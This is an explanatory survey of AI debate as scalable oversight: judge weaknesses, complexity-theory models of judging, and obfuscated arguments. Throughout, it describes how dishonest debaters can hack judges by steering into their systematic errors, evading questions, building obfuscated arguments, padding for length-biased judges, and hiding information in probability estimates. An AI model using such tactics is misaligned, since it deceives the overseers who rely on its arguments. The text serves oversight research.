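# Weaknesses of the human judge in AI debate, and how judges are modelled

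## How an AI debate works and what it asks of the judge

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors.

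The usual way to train a language model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one, just as people can recognise a backflip without being able to do one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, and then training rewards the flaw too. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any reply. In a debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until they reach something the judge can decide.

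### The protocol

In the simplest version, which Irving and his co-authors set out for question answering, a debate goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

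In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can measure how often the judge picks the correct answer. The debater assigned the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either system may "believe".

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater has mentioned the beaches or the price of flights. But if both are skilled, each has picked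 the line of argument most likely to win, so the result is some evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by counting the score at the end of a game, even without being able to assess the individual moves.

To keep debates short, the rules let a debater win by refuting one of the opponent's claims, even if the opponent made several. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, the judge has to rule against that debater because of the misleading argument. Irving and colleagues expected that people might find this hard.

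The verdict then becomes a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one debater write a solution to a mathematics problem and another criticise it, with a weaker AI model standing in for the human judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training makes the debaters produce more of the kinds of statement that earned high rewards. Usually a single model plays both sides, so it improves by debating itself. Human judges could not read all the debates, so in the original proposal another model learns to predict their verdicts and decides most of the debates for them. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

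Debaters learn to make the arguments that win, and the judge alone decides which ones do. The correct answer is not used in this training. Kenton and colleagues knew the answers to their problems but used them only to measure the results.

### Why lying is supposed to lose

Irving and colleagues base the whole method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a game in which two people see a photograph and the judge does not. One truthfully says that it shows a cat and marks the spot where the cat's green eye is. The other, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The first player points out that grass would continue above and below the marked spot. The dishonest player has to support each lie with another, and the honest player has to find only one place where the story fails. At the end, a player may show the judge a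 single pixel, which cannot be faked. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

The claim depends on several conditions. The two debaters must be roughly equal in strength, so that the honest one can find the flaw. The judge must have something to check, because no argument can settle how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The judge must also recognise a good refutation, since a sound one that leaves the judge unconvinced doesn't help the debater win. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, express the condition in terms of strategy, writing that debate encourages truth only if the most successful way to win is to inform the judge rather than to trick or confuse the judge or drag out the argument. The 2018 paper proves that, under perfect play, a judge with modest powers can settle questions far harder than it could answer alone,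 but the judge in that proof is an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

The word "lie" can mislead, since a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four AI models consistently took on moral and other contested questions, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured, which fits the claim. Yet when another model compared arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment is more about conviction than truth. It still suggests that a judge should not treat a well-made argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

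### Judge accuracy and consultancy

The standard measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%, and a high score may only mean that the questions were easy or that the judge already knew the answers.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they named consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge may ask questions, and the consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument in both conditions. The difference is that a debater has an opponent with a motive to object. In their experiment, people played all the roles, and judges were correct 84%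 of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy.

Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which one persuasive expert may be wrong and the person judging cannot tell. It is a harsh version of RLHF because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary AI assistant does not set out to do. If debate outperforms consultancy, that is good evidence that an opponent helps the judge, but weaker evidence that debate would improve on the way companies train their models now.

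### Time, knowledge and bias

A judge can fail to recognise a good refutation for different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

The simplest demand on the judge is time. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at once. Each step may look sound to the judge, who can still lose track of the whole argument. Michael and colleagues accounted for time in their scoring. They deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra round, on a scale where moving from an even guess to certainty in the correct answer was worth one point. This gave judges a reason to stop when they expected to learn little from another round.

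A judge may also lack the knowledge that a question requires. To decide whether an injury resulted from medical malpractice, a judge may need to understand both medicine and law, and unlimited reading time is little help to someone who misunderstands the terms. Debate can partly get around this problem. If both sides accept that A is the only B, and that there is only one C for each B, a judge can check what follows without knowing what the letters stand for. It is less clear whether people do this reliably with real technical vocabulary, where a familiar word may have an unfamiliar meaning.

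More time may help a hurried judge, and a quoted source may help an ignorant one, but a judge who has both can still be consistently biased. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon or padding. They gave the devices to the right side as often as to the wrong one. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

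### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a judge decides 90 of every 100 ordinary debates correctly. If the ten mistakes fell at random, no debater could count on them. The honest debater would win nine times in ten, so over many debates honesty would clearly earn more reward than dishonesty.

Human mistakes are usually concentrated in particular kinds of dispute. Suppose a judge is always wrong when a dispute depends on conditional probabilities and always right otherwise. If one ordinary debate in ten depends on them, the judge is right 90% of the time. But if the dishonest debater learns to steer half of all debates towards conditional probabilities, the judge gets all of those wrong and nine tenths of the rest right. Accuracy falls to 45%, worse than a coin toss, even though the judge is as able as before. The debater doesn't need to plan this. When a statement happens to move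 a debate into the judge's weak area, the debater wins and is rewarded, which makes similar statements more common.

A systematic error is a mistake that a judge makes predictably on some kind of question. Asking the same judge again removes random noise but not systematic errors. Judge hacking means winning a debate through such errors instead of by being right.

In the first debate experiment, debate made the judge more accurate overall, but a detail of the rules affected where its remaining errors fell. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and used it as the judge, while two programs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time and its errors were fairly scattered. With pixels chosen by the debaters, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated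 on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only the lit pixels of a digit, so the honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the experiment by Michael and colleagues, Bowman (2023) reported that after months of practice and feedback the human judges still ruled confidently for the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman worried that some of these errors might come from blind spots that no training removes. An error rate of 6% is small for a reading test, but these errors are the cases in which training rewards a dishonest debater.

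*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from the assumption that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction of questions. That could mean a fraction of the questions people normally meet, or of the questions skilled debaters end up putting to them. The two sets may have little in common, and most of the debaters' questions could come from the small fraction of normal questions that people get wrong. For this reason, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list as an assumption that human judgements are reliable over the "relevant distribution" of questions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern outside debate, arguing that when AI agents do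 safety research under pressure to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will mainly be those the reviewers are least likely to catch.

The honest debater can partly counter this, because it is learning too and has every reason to steer the dispute back to questions the judge handles reliably, or to warn the judge about the trick. A judge with a 10% error rate is therefore at risk of being misled, but not certain to be. The outcome depends on whether the honest debater can undo the steering, which may well vary with the kind of error. The two sides are not automatically balanced, either. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic write longer and longer texts until it won on almost every problem, because their stand-in judge favoured length. They think the players will probably hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

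### The case for testing on people

Computer science alone cannot work out how many such weak spots people have, or whether an opponent can make up for them. Irving and Askell (2019) made this argument to psychologists and others who study human judgement in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier that removes biases and adds reasoning the judge could not have done alone if the judge is strong enough, but makes the biases of a weak judge worse, because the best strategy is then to exploit them. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, but called this only an intuition and said they did not know which side of it people fall on.

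AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Each experiment was meant to answer the question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Honesty might win among debaters picked at random simply because none of them had practised lying. The experimenters would therefore have to train debaters, or select those who win most, before measuring the judge, and even then somebody might later find a more effective lie.

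Good tasks for debate experiments are hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer while the judge does not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The liar must also not be exposed by human limitations that an AI system might not share. In the photograph game, for example, a judge can ask each side to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. A human liar stumbles, but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell worried mostly about experiments that wrongly make debate look safe because people are poor or reluctant liars.

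In one of their own informal trials, two debaters argued before a layperson about whether two classes of computational problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could interrupt with questions throughout, and everyone who judged it got it right. Two debates prove very little, but the first shows that a judge can go wrong without any brilliant deception, through an ordinary gap in knowledge that the format gave nobody a chance to notice.

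AI systems can now act as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates that the human participants judged. This avoids the problem of human debaters being reluctant to lie, but the condition about winning strategies still applies. The model followed instructions to argue for a side and had no training against those judges, so the judges may not have read the arguments that would fool them most often.

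## How little a judge needs to read, in theory

A mathematical model of debate can cover every argument the debaters could make, while an experiment tests only the ones they happen to make. But the model has to replace the human judge with something simpler. Most theoretical work on debate treats the judge as a verifier, a procedure that can check only a little but makes no mistakes in what it checks. Because this judge has no biases, the model separates limited attention from human judges' other weaknesses.

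### A fast judge that makes no mistakes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues limited their judge to polynomial time and asked which problems it could decide with different kinds of help.

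Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P, those that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. With one debater and no opponent, it can decide questions in NP, where a "yes" has evidence that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. For example, it may be very hard to discover whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. A debater who knows such a combination can state it, and the judge can check it by putting the values into the formula.

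Other claims have no evidence that short. To prove alone that a move in Go wins against every reply, a debater would have to set out a tree of games far too large to read. In a debate, the judge needs to see only one game, because if the move has a flaw, the opponent has every reason to play the reply that exposes it. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after one debater, Alice, has said x and the other, Bob, has replied y. Alice can win if there is some x for which H is in her favour for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

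Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds the range is down to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, although checking the whole range would be infeasible.

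Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. But it led them to hope that the strength of the AI systems, rather than the weakness of the judge, would limit what debate can answer. However, the judge in this model reads the whole debate, and polynomial time can still mean far more reading than any person would do.

### A judge that sees four pixels

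The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues was the first working model of a judge who can read very little. They ran one version in which the classifier received six of the 784 pixels in an image, and another in which it received only four.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

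In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start and keep to it. The rise from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels overstates what debate added, because the classifier chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but only between the two claimed digits in debate. The version without commitment allows a fairer comparison, because the classifier chose among all ten digits in debate too, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy still rose by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though the liar picked half of the pixels.

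Commitment narrows the judge's choice and also stops the liar from picking a digit to fit the pixels already on view. With commitment, the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked, and honesty still did much better. The debaters were also well equipped to find the judge's weak points, because before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations and scored them with the classifier itself. But everything this judge read was true, since neither side could lie about a pixel.

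### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits it reads. The paper considers yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. The Debate Query Complexity of such a question is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, in a protocol where the honest debater can always force the correct verdict. The judge can choose each bit based on those it has already read. The debaters can write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

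Their main tool is cross-examination, an idea from work at OpenAI in 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe. In the form that matters here, one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for instance, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the gates are connected. Suppose Alice argues that the answer is "no", which means that the last gate should produce 0:

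1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own list ends in 1, he names the last gate.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob has named.
4. The judge reads Alice's output for that gate and the two bits that go into it.
5. If the output breaks the gate's rule, or if the gate is the last one and its output is 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

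If the answer is "no", Alice can write down the true output of every gate, and Bob has no error to point out. If the answer is "yes", a list of true outputs ends in 1 and Alice loses at once. To make the list end in 0, she has to falsify the output of at least one gate, and Bob names one such gate to the judge, who never finds out what most of the circuit does.

For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log2(s) + 3 bits, because naming a gate takes log2(s) bits and checking it takes three more.

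Suppose a circuit has 2^20 (1,048,576) gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, which takes more than a million bits. Bob replies with the 20 bits that identify one gate, say gate 700,001. The judge finds that this is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, but Alice has written its output as 1. That is impossible, so Alice loses. The judge has read 23 bits (Bob's 20, the two inputs and the output), or about one in every 46,000 bits of the debate. If the circuit were twice as large, the judge would read 24 bits.

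### Why the reading grows so slowly

For a hard question, a circuit that computes the answer directly may be impossibly large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying cross-examination to the judge's computation instead. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading the whole transcript. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation that judge would have done, Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong, and the actual judge checks only that gate.

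The amount of reading therefore depends on the work needed to judge the debate in full, not the work needed to answer the question alone. If full judging takes n^c gates, naming one of them takes c × log2(n) bits. This leads to their main theorem, that debate can efficiently decide exactly those questions for which the judge needs to read O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n. The precise class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. The converse holds because there are only polynomially many places a judge who reads so few bits could ever look, so the debaters can leave out the rest of a longer debate.

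The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, then for each of those bits, some sequence of reads must lead the judge to it. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of possible sequences, so the judge needs to read at least about log2(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

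Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the lower limit for an input of that length, and the number achieved with cross-examination depends on how much work is being checked, measured by the size of the circuit. If full judging takes n^3 gates, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very little.

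These savings depend on what the debaters may say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) considers debates in which the debaters can only reveal individual facts and the judge will hear at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether an even or odd number of switches are on. The judge learns nothing about the answer until every switch has been revealed. With cross-examination, Alice could instead write down whether the count is even or odd after each switch, and Bob could point to a step she got wrong. For 1,025 switches, that takes 1,024 gates, and the judge reads 13 bits.

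Kovařík and Carey also show how a dishonest debater can exhaust the judge's patience. The dishonest debater raises a fact that seems to refute the honest side, and the honest debater has to use a turn to present another fact that cancels it. If the explanation requires several facts, answering one misleading point takes several turns. Eventually the judge stops listening and goes with a first impression. Cross-examination avoids this because Bob gets only one objection and the judge resolves it.

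### Debaters with limited computing power

So far the debaters have had unlimited computing power, which means an honest debater might need a search that no real system could carry out to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires the honest debater to win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater's work and the judge's are limited.

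They also treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. Alice cannot write out a person's judgement gate by gate, so she writes out her reasoning together with her predictions of what a person would say at each point. Bob names a step he disputes, and an actual person judges that step. If an AI system drafts a contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, a person would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

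People often disagree, so another version has Alice estimate how many would give each answer. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate. The number of ratings needed does not grow with the length of the review, but it does grow with how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the estimates. If the conclusion's probability can shift by no more than the estimates do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants were chosen for a proof, so they are not an estimate of how many ratings would be needed in practice.

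Such general results need an opponent. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted system can prove any true claim in PSPACE to a fast verifier, but the proof relies on the inner workings of the computation, so it fails when the computation consults an oracle such as a human judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They design single-system protocols in which the judge spot-checks a few answers, for cases where changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. When a single wrong answer could change the result, spot checks can miss it, and no such protocol works in general.

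### What the results assume about judges and debaters

In these proofs, a judge who reads only one step and misreads it can pick the wrong winner, even if the rest of the argument is sound. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of human effort. The judge in the example can understand the 23 bits only because the judge already knows how the circuit is wired, but a step in a legal argument may depend on definitions and earlier findings that a person would also have to read.

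The question must also break down into steps that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. By calling it the first mistake, the debater accepts everything before it and cannot switch to another objection later. The judge may not know what the lemma means, so the debaters must narrow the dispute to an inference that the judge can follow. This seems possible in mathematics. Many practical questions require weighing several kinds of evidence, and Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate handles these correctly unless the evidence combines by some simple rule, such as addition.

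Even where the honest debater has a winning strategy, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn the judge's rule from successive verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give correct answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. The earlier theorems concern perfect play, so this result does not contradict them, but it weakens the inference that training will produce honesty because honesty can win.

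The theorems guarantee a correct verdict, but they don't restrict what else the debaters lead the judge to believe. In the version with human ratings, Alice's estimates need only be close to the truth, because raters cannot measure an exact share. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can shift each estimate slightly within this margin to send the judge information unrelated to the question. She can send very little per round, but it can add up over a long debate, and she can still win. More generally, a debater can choose which true claims to present and in what order.

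Finally, Bob has to find the error. In a circuit he can do this by recomputing every gate, but in an ordinary argument Alice may support a claim with sub-claims, and each of those with more, and finding the false one may be much harder than making them up. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that doubly-efficient debate can settle such an argument with a single human judgement, but only if the debaters work through the whole tree of claims. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the third level of sub-claims contains 970,299.

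Li and colleagues let Bob choose a sub-claim at random, provided that the argument does not depend on just a few of its sub-claims. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support her claim, and names 66 that she says do. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so a random pick finds one of these about a quarter of the time. If she names only 50, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that a few false sub-claims could overturn her argument.

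The drawback is that the judge has to read more. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches the lie in at least one run out of 64 on average. Catching it with 99% probability therefore takes about 300 runs, each with its own human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such arguments if it can only request human judgements, without access to how they are made. Their method also excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold, because one false step among 99 makes the whole argument fail.

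## Arguments too long for anyone to check

A judge who reads one step of an argument relies on the honest debater to point to the step with the error. This can fail, as researchers at OpenAI found in 2019 while testing debates between people. After closing several loopholes in the rules, they came across a kind of argument whose error neither the judge nor the honest debater could find.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

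Barnes and colleagues wanted rules under which a layperson could reliably tell which of two experts was right. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse many people. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judges were supposed to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

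At first the debaters exchanged free text and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. The crowdworkers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when the judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on the task.

Much of the trouble came from debaters evading questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered, so Barnes and colleagues introduced a structured format. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the debate on the small point that remains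 at the end.

The narrower claims then turned out to be ambiguous. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack. Cross-examination was a way to force the debater to choose one. In its original form, it meant questioning a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to go back and replay part of the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

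In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described several more problems and the rules they had added to deal with them:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | A debater can make the overall implication the subject of the next round |
| A debater returns to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next subject costs a little of the debater's score |
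| A debater says 99.99% when the right probability is 98%, and looks better 98% of the time | The score measures the accuracy of the probabilities, so the rare failure is expensive |
| The honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Debaters judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true |

To qualify as a judge, a person also had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

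### How the honest debater gets lost

Barnes ran into the harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. As the honest debater, Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt water farther. Barnes knew this conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't find a fault in it.

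Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps support the wrong answer. The debater asserts the sub-claim, then repeats the process many times. By the end, either the debater's answer is right or the argument contains enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

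Their example of this trick from formal logic starts with a false statement F and a statement A that neither debater can evaluate. The dishonest debater argues for F from two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the error is "A", because logic counts "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, the error is "if A, then F". The honest debater knows this but can't say which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then split both claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can evaluate, to get four claims of which one is false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

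The same thing can happen in the debate about counting the primes below 2^100, where Bob had to say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. If he can only estimate roughly, he may know that her total is too high without knowing which half is wrong. Alice can split the excess evenly between the two halves, then split it again in the next round. By the time the range is small enough for Bob to count exactly, her claim about it is probably correct.

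### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument that depends on every one of its 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows there is an error but not where it is. A judge who checks five steps at random finds it 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the judge finds nothing wrong and has slightly more reason to trust the argument. The judge would have to check 95 steps to find the error with 95% probability.

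The honest debater truthfully estimates that any given step has a 1% chance of being wrong. This sounds like a weak objection. The opponent of a sound argument could say the same, and every step the judge checked in that argument would also hold.

The number of errors may also be unknown. If each of the 100 steps is independently 99% likely to be true, no single step looks doubtful, but the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the judge to be 90% confident in the whole argument, each step would need to be about 99.9% likely. The judge would therefore have to repeatedly tell a 99% likely step from a 99.9% likely one, which few people can do even on subjects they know well.

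Honest arguments have the same problem. Barnes and Christiano began writing out sound arguments for two of their physics questions, and each had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Where the arguments reached claims for the judge to decide, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

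A judge may be able to spot some obfuscated arguments by their style, but not others. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that it has factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor means very little when factors are so hard to find. They saw no such giveaway in their physics arguments.

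The judge also can't assume that a long argument with many necessary steps is dishonest, since honest arguments can have that form too. Requiring debaters to give their real reasons for a belief doesn't work either, because a layperson can't check some good reasons. For example, an expert may distrust a way of setting up a problem because similar ones have gone badly before. The expert then has to build a different, longer argument for the judge, and may not be able to find the errors in an opponent's long argument.

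Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checking would expose it when wrong. The argument must be either short enough for this or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps do. This was far less than the hope that debate could solve problems in PSPACE. They wrote that if the debaters can run only polynomial-time algorithms, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a fast judge who may use random numbers can check a written proof. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess, and leaves a remedy to further research.

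The evidence came from a small group of people working on physics puzzles. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the example arguments and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logical construction proves that obfuscation is possible, but not that it is easy in ordinary subjects.

### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to make the debater write down the entire argument, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in doubly-efficient debate. But an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation that people can't follow, while the version they can follow is enormously longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that the system may be unable to write out that longer version. The debaters then have to explore the argument one branch at a time, which makes obfuscation possible.

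Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branching but no longer require the opponent to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes".
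2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and states how it follows from them.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim to be the new current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

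Before the last round, the rewards depend on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim 70%, but his probabilities for its sub-claims imply 90%. If Alice said that 70% was too low, she gains 0.2 on average, multiplied by the stake for that round. She loses the same amount if she said it was too high, and gets nothing if she said it was about right. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces Bob's new estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and vice versa. The stakes grow by a constant factor every round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and correcting himself later.

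Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob assigns to her answer. Bob tries to tell the truth, so this reward favours correct answers.

Suppose Alice presents all 100 steps of the false argument in a single round, and one step is wrong. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true, with exactly one of them wrong. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds the step true and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" doesn't help her either, so Bob doesn't lose on average even though he doesn't know where the error is.

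### The stability assumption

Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true, he can still say that the conclusion is certainly false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows that he is lying, but she can gain at most 0.01 in the last round, because no single probability is off by more than that.

Alice does much better if her conclusion would hold even with some of its supporting steps wrong. Suppose she claims that most of 99 papers support a finding, and all 99 do. To deny this consistently, Bob has to say that at least 50 of the papers don't support the finding. His probabilities for the 99 papers must then be wrong by an average of at least 50/99, or about 0.51. Alice picks the paper he has misjudged most and gains at least that much.

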